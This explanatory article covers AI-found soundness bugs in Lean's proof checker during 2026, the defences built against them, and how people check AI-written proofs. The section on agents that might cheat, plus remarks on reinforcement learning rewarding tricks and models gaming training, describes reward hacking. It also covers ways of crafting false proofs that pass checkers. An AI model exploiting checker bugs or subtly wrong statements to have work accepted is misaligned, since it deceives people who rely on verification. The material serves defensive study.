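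Under Signal Shot's plan, people are responsible for the specifications and also check that the agents' proofs are readable and easy to maintain, which the kernel doesn't check (Tegmark, 2026). People could hardly have done that for the 6.5 million lines in DeepMind's project. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes the DeepMind project as saying that human experts reviewed every specification and the agents then picked out one percent of the codebase for a second look, and a commenter on his post asked who would read the rest.

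Nobody needs to read the proofs, but considerable work remains. One percent of 6.5 million lines is 65,000, nearly four times the combined size of Cedar's Lean model and production code. The theorems also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. A mistake in those lines could make a true theorem irrelevant to Signal's users without causing any proof to fail.

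## Faults found in Lean's proof checker in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean accept a proof of something false. Mistral had called Lean "a perfect verifier" in its March announcement. These faults matter because, if nobody reads a proof as long as DeepMind's, trust in it depends on the program that checked it.

By March, a researcher using Claude had already found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the older proof assistant from which Leanstral translated its example program. Lean had a good record. In *Lean4Lean*, a paper about verifying a checker for Lean, Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that 2026 was different because AI models became very good at finding bugs and began writing more and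 larger proofs. Some people therefore wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof.

A single soundness bug is serious because anything follows from a contradiction. If Lean accepted that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number *n* would give 0 = *n*, so all natural numbers would be equal. Lean's proposition `False` should have no proof, and anyone who can prove it can prove every other statement.

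The first Lean case of the summer was a minor kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. Exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean while Lean processes a file, as tactics do. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a metaprogram in that position already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Anyone who checked proofs with comparator was safe from the bug.

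### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan, who had fuzzed lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report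 and released it the same day.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. The type is nested if those values sit inside another structure, as in a tree where each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel checks such a definition by rewriting it as a group of simpler types. In certain unusual definitions, the rewriting dropped one part, so the kernel never checked that part and it could contain an expression that made no sense.

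Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because the elaborator checks that part before the kernel receives the definition. But a metaprogram could skip the elaborator and send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura describes the fault as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic.

Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it accepted the disproof because an unrelated bug in how it handled another kind of expression let the hidden expression through. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

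The Collatz disproof shows that an attacker can get one false proof past two checkers by exploiting a different bug in each. This weakens the common argument for a second checker, which is that two programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake. A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, would not have helped either, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel and contained the same bug.

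Kumar does not seem to have fooled experts for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay from September 2026, anyone who reviewed the disproof could discover the cheat, and so could Claude. The essay calls the disproof a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a rival proof checker that Kumar helped to write. But a false proof that a company's file parser never crashes would attract hardly any of the suspicious readers that a disproof of a famous conjecture does.

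### The August bug hunt

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes in the release of 10 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the six faults as soundness problems and one as a possible soundness problem. One of them could also mislead someone who used comparator with only the official kernel. De Moura reports that Nanoda caught all six.

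Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. Lean's developers fixed them in a release on 21 August, and de Moura published a second postmortem three days later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records how nanoda fared against each:

| Fault | Nanoda |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer to a question could depend on what it had been asked before | Rejected the false proofs |
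| The kernel failed to reject a malformed expression when deciding whether it was a proposition | Accepted the false proof |
| A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory | Unaffected, because it doesn't use that runtime |

The first of these faults came from the way the kernel saved time when checking whether two expressions mean the same thing, which it has to do constantly. The check never matches expressions that differ in meaning, but it sometimes misses a match. It might match A with B and B with C, yet fail to match A with C. To avoid repeating checks, the kernel stored successful matches in groups, so once it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as a match. That result was correct, but the kernel would have given a different one if it had run the checks in another order. An OpenAI agent wrote two attacks that used this dependence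 on order to make the kernel build a rule that was inconsistent with its own type.

The runtime fault was related to the overflow that Gopinathan's fuzzers had found through lean-zip. Lean counts a program's references to each object to determine when to free the object's memory. The count had 32 bits and could wrap around after about 4.3 billion references. An attacker needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory to exploit this.

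Lean's developers also found that its portable Linux releases had included version 6.1.2 of GMP, a library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's kernel is only a few thousand lines long, but it depends on a good deal of other code that an audit of those lines would not cover.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three August attacks needed deliberately constructed input. A mathematician who writes proofs in the usual way is very unlikely to trigger the faults by accident, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust, as companies would under Mistral's proposal.

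### A Fermat proof that fits the margin

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with Lean's usual check marks beside it. Anthropic's genuine proof had taken 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* says the company found the underlying bug while trying out a new code-review skill with GPT-5.6.

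This time the bug was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's definition in Lean's logic returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Native evaluation, which turns the results of compiled code into axioms, therefore produced a false axiom that contradicted what the kernel could prove from the definition. Fermat's theorem followed from this contradiction.

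Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report. Making the compiled function agree with its definition took five days.

Anyone who ran `#print axioms` on the theorem would have seen the trick, because the list included a fourth axiom whose name indicated native evaluation. A project with a rule like NASA JPL's, which allows only the three standard axioms, would have rejected the proof automatically. Independent kernels can't check such proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

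### What each defence covers

The axiom list would have shown nothing wrong with the Collatz disproof. A kernel bug lets a false proof through without any additional axiom, so that attack needed a different defence:

| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the axioms | Missing proofs, added axioms, native evaluation | Kernel bugs, misleading statements |
| Comparing the statement with a trusted copy | Weakened theorems, redefined terms | A trusted copy that is itself wrong |
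| Rechecking the proof in a separate process | Code that tampers with Lean while it runs | Bugs in the kernel's own rules |
| Using several kernels | Bugs in only some of them | A proof that exploits a bug in each |

Comparing statements is necessary even when the kernel works correctly. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a file that redefines the plus sign for natural numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0", which is true under that definition because 1 × 0 = 0. The file builds, its axiom list contains no suspect axioms, and Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. In another discussion that month, Rute (2025) pointed out that a file can also make a theorem disappear, so that the kernel receives nothing to check and reports no errors.

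SafeVerify and comparator both catch these tricks because they compare the submission with a trusted file. In 2025, Rute expected that good standards of this kind would leave only very ingenious attacks, such as exploiting a true kernel bug. AI models were finding such bugs within little more than a year.

Comparator also deals with the third row of the table, where a malicious file might alter the kernel's memory or insert a theorem that the kernel never saw. An older tool, lean4checker, catches simple tampering by rerunning the kernel on Lean's stored compiled files, but it does not check that their structure is valid. Comparator exports the proof from its sandbox as plain data, which the kernels read without running any of the submitter's code. This protected comparator's users from Hulin's bug but not from the Collatz bug, since the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms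 that the faulty definition survived the export.

Of the measures in the table, only checking proofs with several kernels could have stopped the Collatz disproof, and only if users had kept the kernels up to date. Lean's developers now track nanoda's changes daily, and comparator's public website runs nanoda by default. According to Lean's guide, people who run all these checks must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, that no proof exploits bugs in all the kernels at once, and that the theorem in the trusted file means what its reader thinks it means.

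### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Two days after the Collatz fix, Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the problem lay in Lean's design. He made two criticisms.

The first is that the kernel contains too much. Isabelle and its relatives HOL Light and HOL4 start from a small amount of logic. Their developers built inductive types and recursive functions on top of it by proving from the basic axioms that the constructions work. A mistake in one of these constructions makes a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq build rules for such features into the kernel, where a mistake can make the whole system unsound. Paulson says that several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from the kernel's handling of pattern matching in recursive functions.

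Paulson also objects to storing proofs. In the 1970s, Robin Milner designed a programming language in which theorems belong to a protected type, and only the rules of inference can create a value of that type, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof. Lean keeps a complete proof term, partly so that other programs can check it. Paulson compares storing proofs to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the kernel missed.

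Paulson writes that a monstrous new bug might turn up in Isabelle tomorrow, and recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle to people who care most about soundness. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write.

De Moura defended stored proofs in the postmortem on 1 August, in reply to people who wanted to restrict metaprogramming. An attacker can bypass any such restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process, and it can do so because a proof term is data that can move between programs. He also counts the Collatz case as a partial success for independent checking, because the false proof had to exploit two separate bugs.

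The evidence supports Paulson on the size of the kernel. The Collatz bug was in the rules for inductive types, and the two August attacks on the kernel's stored matches also corrupted a rule for such a type. In August, Breitner, who works on Lean, took an approach much like the one Paulson recommends and published lean-inductive-models, a tool that rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt version follows the required rules. The tool catches both attacks.

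Paulson's remark about independent checkers was out of date within weeks. Nanoda caught all six faults from the first search and both attacks on the stored matches, all of which had got past the official kernel. These results show that a second checker usually works when the first fails, but they came from tests by people looking for bugs, so they don't show how often it would stop somebody who was trying to deceive.

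Stored proofs also suit the situation Mistral describes, in which a company receives a proof from a machine it has no reason to trust. The company can check a file of plain data without running any code from the model. But Paulson is right that stored proofs are a burden. De Moura acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the current method of external checking can't handle the largest AI-written projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

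### Kernels with proofs of their own

Finding bugs cannot show that none are left. In October, Lean's developers released two kernels with machine-checked proofs about themselves. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and its proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner.

Con-leche's theorem is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A model here is a translation that turns each Lean type into a set and each expression of that type into a member of the set. If [*e*] stands for the translation of *e*, then whenever con-leche accepts an expression *e* of type *T*,

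[*e*] ∈ [*T*].

The translation turns the type `False` into the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would translate to a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche can't accept such a proof, whatever the input. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof.

The theorem is an incomplete specification, because a checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy it. Con-leche's usefulness therefore has to be tested separately. In tests, it accepts all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds on eight processor threads, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

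The theorem rests on several assumptions, including that the set theory behind the model is consistent. The model follows earlier work by Carneiro, who used the standard axioms of set theory plus the existence of certain extremely large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians would readily accept this one.

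Another assumption is circular, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof through, but only if the AI-written proof ran into the bug, by accident or by design, and Breitner didn't notice. Other kernels can recheck the proof, which makes this even less likely.

The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, not the Lean compiler and runtime that con-leche depends on. The overflowing counter from August shows what can go wrong there. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron depends on Rust's compiler and Aeneas, which may have their own bugs but are very unlikely to share one with Lean's runtime. A user who runs both kernels is protected against a fault in either one's compiler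 or runtime, unless a proof exploits faults in both.

One command, `lake check --paranoid`, now runs these two kernels, nanoda, lean4lean and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The proof about lean4lean is unfinished. In July it did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thinks completing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug. According to Breitner, there were rumours by December that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

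Con-leche is among the best examples so far of what Mistral proposed in March. An AI wrote a program and proved an important property of it, so people can rely on that property without reading every line. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the property takes one sentence to state, logicians had worked out the underlying model years earlier, and an expert in Lean's internals supervised the work. The work is also unfinished, because Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel's logic and Breitner has to update con-leche and its proof to match.

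### Agents that might cheat without being asked

In the attacks described so far, people had asked for the attack or were at least looking for bugs. In December, Breitner reported not yet having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

Reinforcement learning may still give agents a reason to try, because it rewards any trick that gets past the checker. Repeated attempts do no harm when the checker is sound, but they also give a model more chances to find a flaw by accident.

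Max and Thomas, who work on formal methods, made a $256 bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. Max bets that by September 2027 somebody will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw may be a kernel exploit or a subtly wrong statement. Max expects models to cheat because reinforcement learning has often produced models that do, and wonders whether a model gaming its training first turned up some of the bugs that OpenAI reported, though no evidence of this has emerged.

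Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but bets that people will notice quickly. A kernel exploit has to pass through the exported file, which experts can inspect in many ways. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code and reloads it, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since a language model can easily produce 100 million lines. Thomas admits having thought less about wrong statements than about attacks on Lean.

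### Kernel faults compared with wrong specifications

In a discussion of theorem bounties by Rute and Hernández (2025), Hernández distinguished two ways a checked proof can mislead. The proof may trick Lean into accepting a contradiction, or its statement may be the wrong one to begin with. People can deal with these two problems in very different ways.

A kernel bug is a fault in one program that all users share, so a single fix protects everyone. Users can then recheck their old proofs with the corrected kernel to see whether any depended on the fault, which takes computing time but hardly any human attention. Other kernels can also expose the bug automatically, when one accepts a proof that another rejects. None of the false proofs described here supported a result that people relied on.

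Unlike a kernel fix, correcting a wrong specification protects only the project it belongs to. Running more kernels can't catch the error, because the proof is valid and they should all accept it. Wrong specifications are also common in honest work, whereas it took hostile input to trigger the kernel bugs. For example, about half of the CLEVER benchmark's specifications contained errors that nobody had planted.

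Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that Lean code provides important evidence, but that AI-written code needs further tests before anyone can rely on it. The post rejects both of the simple conclusions people drew from the year's events, which were that anything checked in Lean must be correct and that soundness bugs make the check nearly worthless.

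The kernel faults therefore add work to Mistral's approach more than they undermine its argument. A company that accepts AI-written proofs should compare the statements with trusted copies, allow only the standard axioms and run several up-to-date kernels, including a verified one. Machines can do nearly all of that, but they can't supply the trusted copy of the statement. Even a perfect verifier would also accept the proof about `mySort`, the sorting function that returns an empty list.

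## AI-written mathematics: what people check after the proof compiles

In its March announcement, Mistral said that human review holds back work in frontier mathematics and critical software. By late 2026, AI models were producing mathematics faster than people could read it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no prose version.

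Between these two releases, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, set out four questions in the Xena post on how far to trust proofs checked in Lean. People should ask them about any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that the paper claims?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

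Software can do nearly all the work on the last three. The first needs somebody who can read Lean and knows the mathematics.

### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks right. Slightly rearranged, it is:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, so the statement above also covers *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3. This makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. There are infinitely many other counterexamples, such as 0³ + 5³ = 5³. Requiring *a* and *b* to be positive would fix the statement.

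The code compiles because `def` only names the proposition and doesn't require a proof of it. Lean checks that the expression is well-formed and has type `Prop`, and a false proposition such as 2 + 2 = 5 also passes that check.

Proving the proposition is another matter. The statement covers every choice of numbers, so anyone who had a proof could apply it to 0, 0, 0 and 3 and get a proof that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³. Lean can calculate that the two sides are equal, and the two results together would prove `False`. So unless Lean has a soundness bug, no proof of the misstated theorem can exist. Its negation takes one line to prove:

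```lean
theorem misstated : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 3 (by norm_num) 0 0 0 (by norm_num)
```

As with program specifications, trying to prove a statement exposes a mistake that makes it false but not one that makes it easier. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built such a mistake into the Goldbach conjecture on purpose. The conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In simplified form, the altered version is:

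for every even *n* ≥ 6, there are primes *p* and *q* such that (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic, the last condition means that *p* + *q* = *n*. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0 in Lean. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every *n* in the statement. Karazoupis tried this pair on 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the right sum only for 6. All six kernels that Karazoupis ran accepted the proof, which used no extra axioms.

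### Lean code in OpenAI's 722 papers

The October papers address 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

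Buzzard's Xena post says that around 45% of the papers (about 325) came with some Lean code. It then refers to 290 theorems with Lean code and doesn't explain the difference. Much of the gap is probably due to counting theorems instead of papers, since several papers can concern the same problem. OpenAI was also still adding code, so the two counts may come from different dates.

For about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. OpenAI supplied a challenge file, which comparator checks proofs against, but the theorem in that file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. If comparator confirmed that the Lean code proves this corollary, a reader who saw only the result might think it had confirmed the conjecture.

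OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company released the papers while some formalizations were unfinished. Readers can still easily assume that the code covers everything. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and related fields, puts a "Lean" badge on each group of papers that has a formalization, but readers have to open the code to learn what it proves.

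OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. None of the three had Lean code. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

Lean is well suited to catching this kind of error. If a proof needs *x* − *y* and the author writes *x* + *y*, the next step usually claims a false equality, and the kernel rejects it. A tired referee may well miss it. The three withdrawals are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all came from one mistake. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would probably have been in one of them.

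A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. An AI that translates a paper into Lean has to produce something that compiles, so if a step in the paper is wrong or vague, it can prove the same theorem a different way.

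If the formal statement is correct, the theorem is true however the AI proved it. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a method from page 12 of the paper needs that page to be right, and the kernel has not checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve, so no program can faithfully translate every possible text. People can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version.

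### Statements that need thousands of lines

Anyone who knows a little Lean can check the two lines of the Fermat example, but some theorems need far more code just to state them. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem states that each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

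Stating this in Lean requires defining every family and every sporadic group, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic ones. Axiom's definitions are in Tau Ceti, an AI-written Lean library. According to Xena, the file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of that library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. A person who trusts the kernel can skip the other 98%, but Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

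Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group. The real Monster would still be a finite simple group, but it would no longer be on the list. The theorem would then be false, so Axiom's system could not have proved it. The same reasoning applies to each of the other groups, so a single proof tests many definitions.

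However, this reasoning doesn't detect a list that is too long. If a mistake in one family's definition let in every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and very easy to prove. An accidental slip is much more likely to break a definition than to widen it in this way, so Buzzard's argument is persuasive for honest work. It gives less protection against a model that has learned to do whatever gets a proof accepted. Somebody should still read the 5,600 lines, or at least prove further facts about the groups they define, such as the number of elements in each.

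A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, is a more demanding case than the classification. It takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. There is no proof to test the statement, so the people who write and review it have to find any mistakes by reading it and trying examples.

### Whether the code compiles

Few people have a computer that can compile the largest proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard tried to compile the code in a sandbox, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete files, and soon ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to say anything about the proof until it compiled. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

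Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard's post on the day of the announcement, gives the proof's length as over 13.4 million lines. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Buzzard also ran comparator, which accepted the proof.

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Claude wrote the Fermat proof much faster, in 11 days. But every check of a proof that long takes computing time, and mathematicians are planning for many more long proofs. Hales mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Its founder, Jared Lichtman, asks people to imagine the next trillion lines, which would be about 75,000 times the length of the Fermat proof.

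Compiling the full theorem also checks that the proof covers every odd prime exponent, which a human referee might otherwise have to confirm. Anthropic's main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and the proof relies on an older result for the smaller odd primes. If the two parts had left out the exponent 13, for example, Lean could not have accepted a proof of the whole theorem.

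Code that compiles today may not compile under a later version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland, a site written by AI models, used Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its pages. *The Footprint Moved*, published on the site, reports that two of the files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. The site had published 25 sets of instructions for rerunning its proofs, but only one specified a Lean version, so readers who followed the others would have used whichever version they had installed.

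### Whether the code proves the theorem as stated

A repository can contain a correct statement and a valid proof of something else. To detect this, comparator checks the finished theorem against a trusted challenge file. If the challenge file imports definitions from the submitted project, a reader has to check those definitions as well. Rute and Hernández therefore recommend challenge files that import nothing beyond Mathlib, so that everyone can see exactly what the proof has to show. This isn't yet possible for the classification theorem because Mathlib doesn't contain the necessary groups.

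The axioms a proof uses can also change without any change to the proof. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that used two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0, because the newer release used a different library proof for one step, and that proof relied on `Classical.choice`. This is not a problem for a project that allows the three standard axioms. But the site had claimed on some pages that its proofs did not use `Classical.choice`, and for eight theorems this was no longer true.

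As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on OpenAI's papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail. Comparator can do most of this checking, but somebody first has to write or approve a challenge file for each of the hundreds of theorems.

### Whether the proof exploits a kernel bug

Since the kernel faults of the summer, people have answered Buzzard's last question by running several kernels on the proof. Agreement between kernels is evidence that the proof is valid, but not that people describe it accurately. Six kernels accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files, but when AI agents compared the site's pages with those files, they found thirteen statements that claimed more than the files proved. Some other pages described a real object when the file proved a result only about a simplified definition of it.

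### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for many numbers *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. Its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are called the trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part ½. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this would give the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

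Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude over months of work. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Referees, who usually judge new proofs, could not have read that much.

The formal statement is short, though, and had been in Mathlib before the proof came out. With slightly simpler punctuation, it is:

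```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

This states that if ζ(*s*) is zero, *s* is not one of the trivial zeros and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The condition that *s* is not 1 is there because a Lean function must return a value everywhere, even where the mathematical zeta function is undefined. A number theorist can check these lines in a few minutes. They would then need to check only Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which many people had already used to prove known facts.

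The checks took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's questions in order, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check, described in Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Used Mathlib's statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed |
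| Does it compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and produced the same export file; Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Two tools matched it with a file that imports only Mathlib; Rubinstein found only the three standard axioms |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers accepted it |

Unlike Buzzard with the Fermat proof, these people didn't depend on a machine from Anthropic. The result also didn't depend on Alpöge's or Claude's honesty, because the statement came from a library that neither controlled and the kernels read the proof as plain data.

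How much people had to read depended much more on the statement than on the length of the proof. Seventeen million lines about familiar objects needed less human reading than the definitions for the classification theorem. Because Alpöge's code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a wider class of functions, Rubinstein's page shows all five of the code's main theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they mean what they should.

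Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The statements were identical, so the existing review of them still applied, and Rubinstein could rerun the checks. Six kernels accepted the new version after five hours. If a written proof were rewritten on that scale, referees would have to start over.

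Torres describes another proof of the same hypothesis, which appeared on 20 November. Alessandro Masullo wrote the 940-page proof without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of Ravi Vakil of Stanford posting the draft, several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find. So AI can also speed up the checking of proofs written in ordinary prose. When a model finds no problem in such a proof, that is much weaker evidence of correctness than a kernel accepting a formal one, but a model can point to a page and explain what is wrong with it.

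### What mathematicians still want

Buzzard was 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was true before Anthropic's formal proof, and wrote in Xena that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about the theorem from it. The proof follows the literature of the 1990s. Buzzard is continuing his own project to formalize a more modern proof, partly because its goals include adding basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and producing a document that lets people explore the argument.

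Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. Rubinstein is working with several AI models on a guide to the proof, which mathematicians would normally have had before they believed the result. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms. It proves none of the thirteen outright, and relies on the Lean code for some parts of the argument.

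In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, calls belief based on a Lean check an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such results but doesn't claim to know they are true unless he has studied them. Mathematicians have always relied on authority to some extent, since hardly anyone has read every proof they cite. A kernel's result is also easier to confirm than a referee's judgment, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. But a referee who accepts a paper has usually learned something from it and can answer questions about it.

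People can understand a proof better by formalizing it themselves. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult theorem of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to Lean FRO, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Scholze described Lean as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle" of the argument. When an AI formalizes a theorem in a few days, nobody gets the experience of working through the proof this way.

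The kernel's check also doesn't show whether a result is worth anyone's time. It would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way it checks Corollary 5.4. With 722 papers published in one day, mathematicians have to decide which ones contain an idea they could use elsewhere. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, and has promised better explanations and citations in future releases.

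*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) shows how researchers can use Lean without giving up their other work. Mitchell Taylor took a Lean course with about ten hours of class time in autumn 2025 and, by Taylor's own account, was probably its worst student. In February 2026, Taylor's colleague Jaume de Dios Pont suggested that language models might now be able to formalize their papers. Within a month, two of their joint papers were in Lean, and more than a dozen people in their field have since done the same.

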